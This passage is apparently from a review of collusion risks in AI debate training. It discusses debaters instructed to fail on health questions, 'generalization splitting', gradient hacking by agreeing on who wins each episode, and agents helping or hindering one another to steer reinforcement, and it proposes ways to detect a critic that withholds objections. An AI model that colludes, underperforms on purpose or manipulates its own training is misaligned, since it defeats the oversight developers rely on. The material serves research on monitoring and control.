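Accuracy on the other subjects returned almost to its original level, but on health questions it recovered much more slowly, and even more slowly when the debates had more rounds. Collusion would produce this pattern, because each extra round gives the debaters another chance to settle on the same wrong answer and to make the judge suspicious of any debater who departs from it.

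But the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on other subjects, so the researchers rejected collusion as the cause. Agreement alone is a fairly crude test. Two debaters who are usually right will often agree because they both give the right answer, so agreement should fall somewhat wherever accuracy is lower. The transcripts also suggest that the debaters weren't colluding. The debaters often revealed why they had chosen a wrong answer, and the judge marked them down for it. They lost more reward for choosing option A than for other wrong answers, and they followed the instruction less and less as training went on.

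#### Generalization splitting

The debaters recovered slowly, which is puzzling if they were failing to collude and losing reward for trying. Brown and colleagues propose an explanation they call generalization splitting. Normally, a model that learns to answer history questions correctly also improves on health questions. The instruction to fail seems to have stopped this transfer, so the debaters had to relearn how to answer health questions from the small share of debates about health.

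They tested the idea by changing the mix of training questions.

| Training questions | With the instruction to fail | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 14% health | Health recovers much more slowly | Both recover quickly |
| 50% health | Both recover at the same rate | Both recover quickly |
| No health questions | Health hardly improves | Both recover quickly |

The most informative result is in the bottom row. Without the instruction, a model that never saw a health question in training improved on them almost as much as on everything else. With the instruction, almost none of the improvement carried over to health questions. Making health questions more common wouldn't by itself eliminate skillful collusion, but it would make a failure to carry improvement from one subject to another matter less.

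The researchers' intuition is that on a health question the model starts by reasoning about how to fail. It then has to answer from a train of thought that never occurred in the other debates, so what it learned in them doesn't apply. The effect didn't appear when they told the debaters to write a haiku before answering health questions, so an unusual opening isn't enough to cause it. They suspect that the answer also has to depend on the earlier reasoning, but they don't claim to understand the mechanism fully.

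Generalization splitting is a practical concern because it doesn't require models to be cunning or to cooperate. A critic could remain poor at finding one kind of flaw because that flaw rarely comes up, even if the judge penalizes the critic for every miss. Training on more examples of that kind would help, but Brown and colleagues could do this only because they had chosen the subject themselves. A developer looking for an unknown weakness wouldn't know which questions to add.

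### Could models steer each other's training?

A debater with goals for the outcome of training might lose some debates on purpose to further them. The post *Gradient hacking* points out that models could agree on which of them wins each episode, even when their rewards are opposed, and so influence which behavior training reinforces. For example, a critic might object weakly whenever the proposer argued in a way that both models aimed to preserve, and forcefully at other times. The average reward would look normal, since every debate would still have a winner.

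*Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement* (Khoriaty and Riché, 2026) extends the idea to agents that work side by side. Such agents could help others that behave in ways they prefer and obstruct those that don't. The agents that received help would complete more tasks and earn more reward, so training would make the preferred behavior more common. An agent that deliberately fails its own tasks gives up reward, but one that helps or hinders others may lose very little, so training may do little to correct it.

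Khoriaty and Riché call their argument conceptual and speculative. It also seems to fit debate less well than teamwork, because in debate a critic that helps the proposer loses exactly as much reward as the proposer gains. They note that the size of such a loss depends on how the developer sets up the rewards.

### How much collusion has appeared in debate training

Researchers have seen very little collusion. Brown and colleagues' debaters shared their weights and were instructed to fail in the same way, which favors collusion, yet they agreed less on the questions where they were supposed to cooperate. In DeepMind's experiment, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and Wells and colleagues' critic ended up condemning every solution. Both critics became less likely to spare the proposer, as expected when the critic and proposer have opposed rewards, and the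 harm came from false objections.

The high rates in the verification game come from very different conditions, with shared rewards, a long memory and feedback that counted obedience as an error. They are a reason to be cautious about letting agents review each other's work over long periods or rewarding a judge jointly with the models it judges, but they aren't an estimate of how often a proposer and critic will collude.

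The little evidence from debate also comes from models with no known reason, apart from a prompt, to protect each other. Kenton and colleagues called their test with deceptive prompts relatively mild, and Brown and colleagues used only small models and multiple-choice questions. Collusion on a single rare subject would be hard to notice in average results. Developers could look for it by planting known errors in solutions and asking the critic about them twice, once in private with a reward for the truth and once in a debate. A critic that regularly finds an error in private but leaves it out of the debate is either protecting the proposer or has learned that the judge won't follow the objection. Repeating the debate with a stronger judge would help to tell which.
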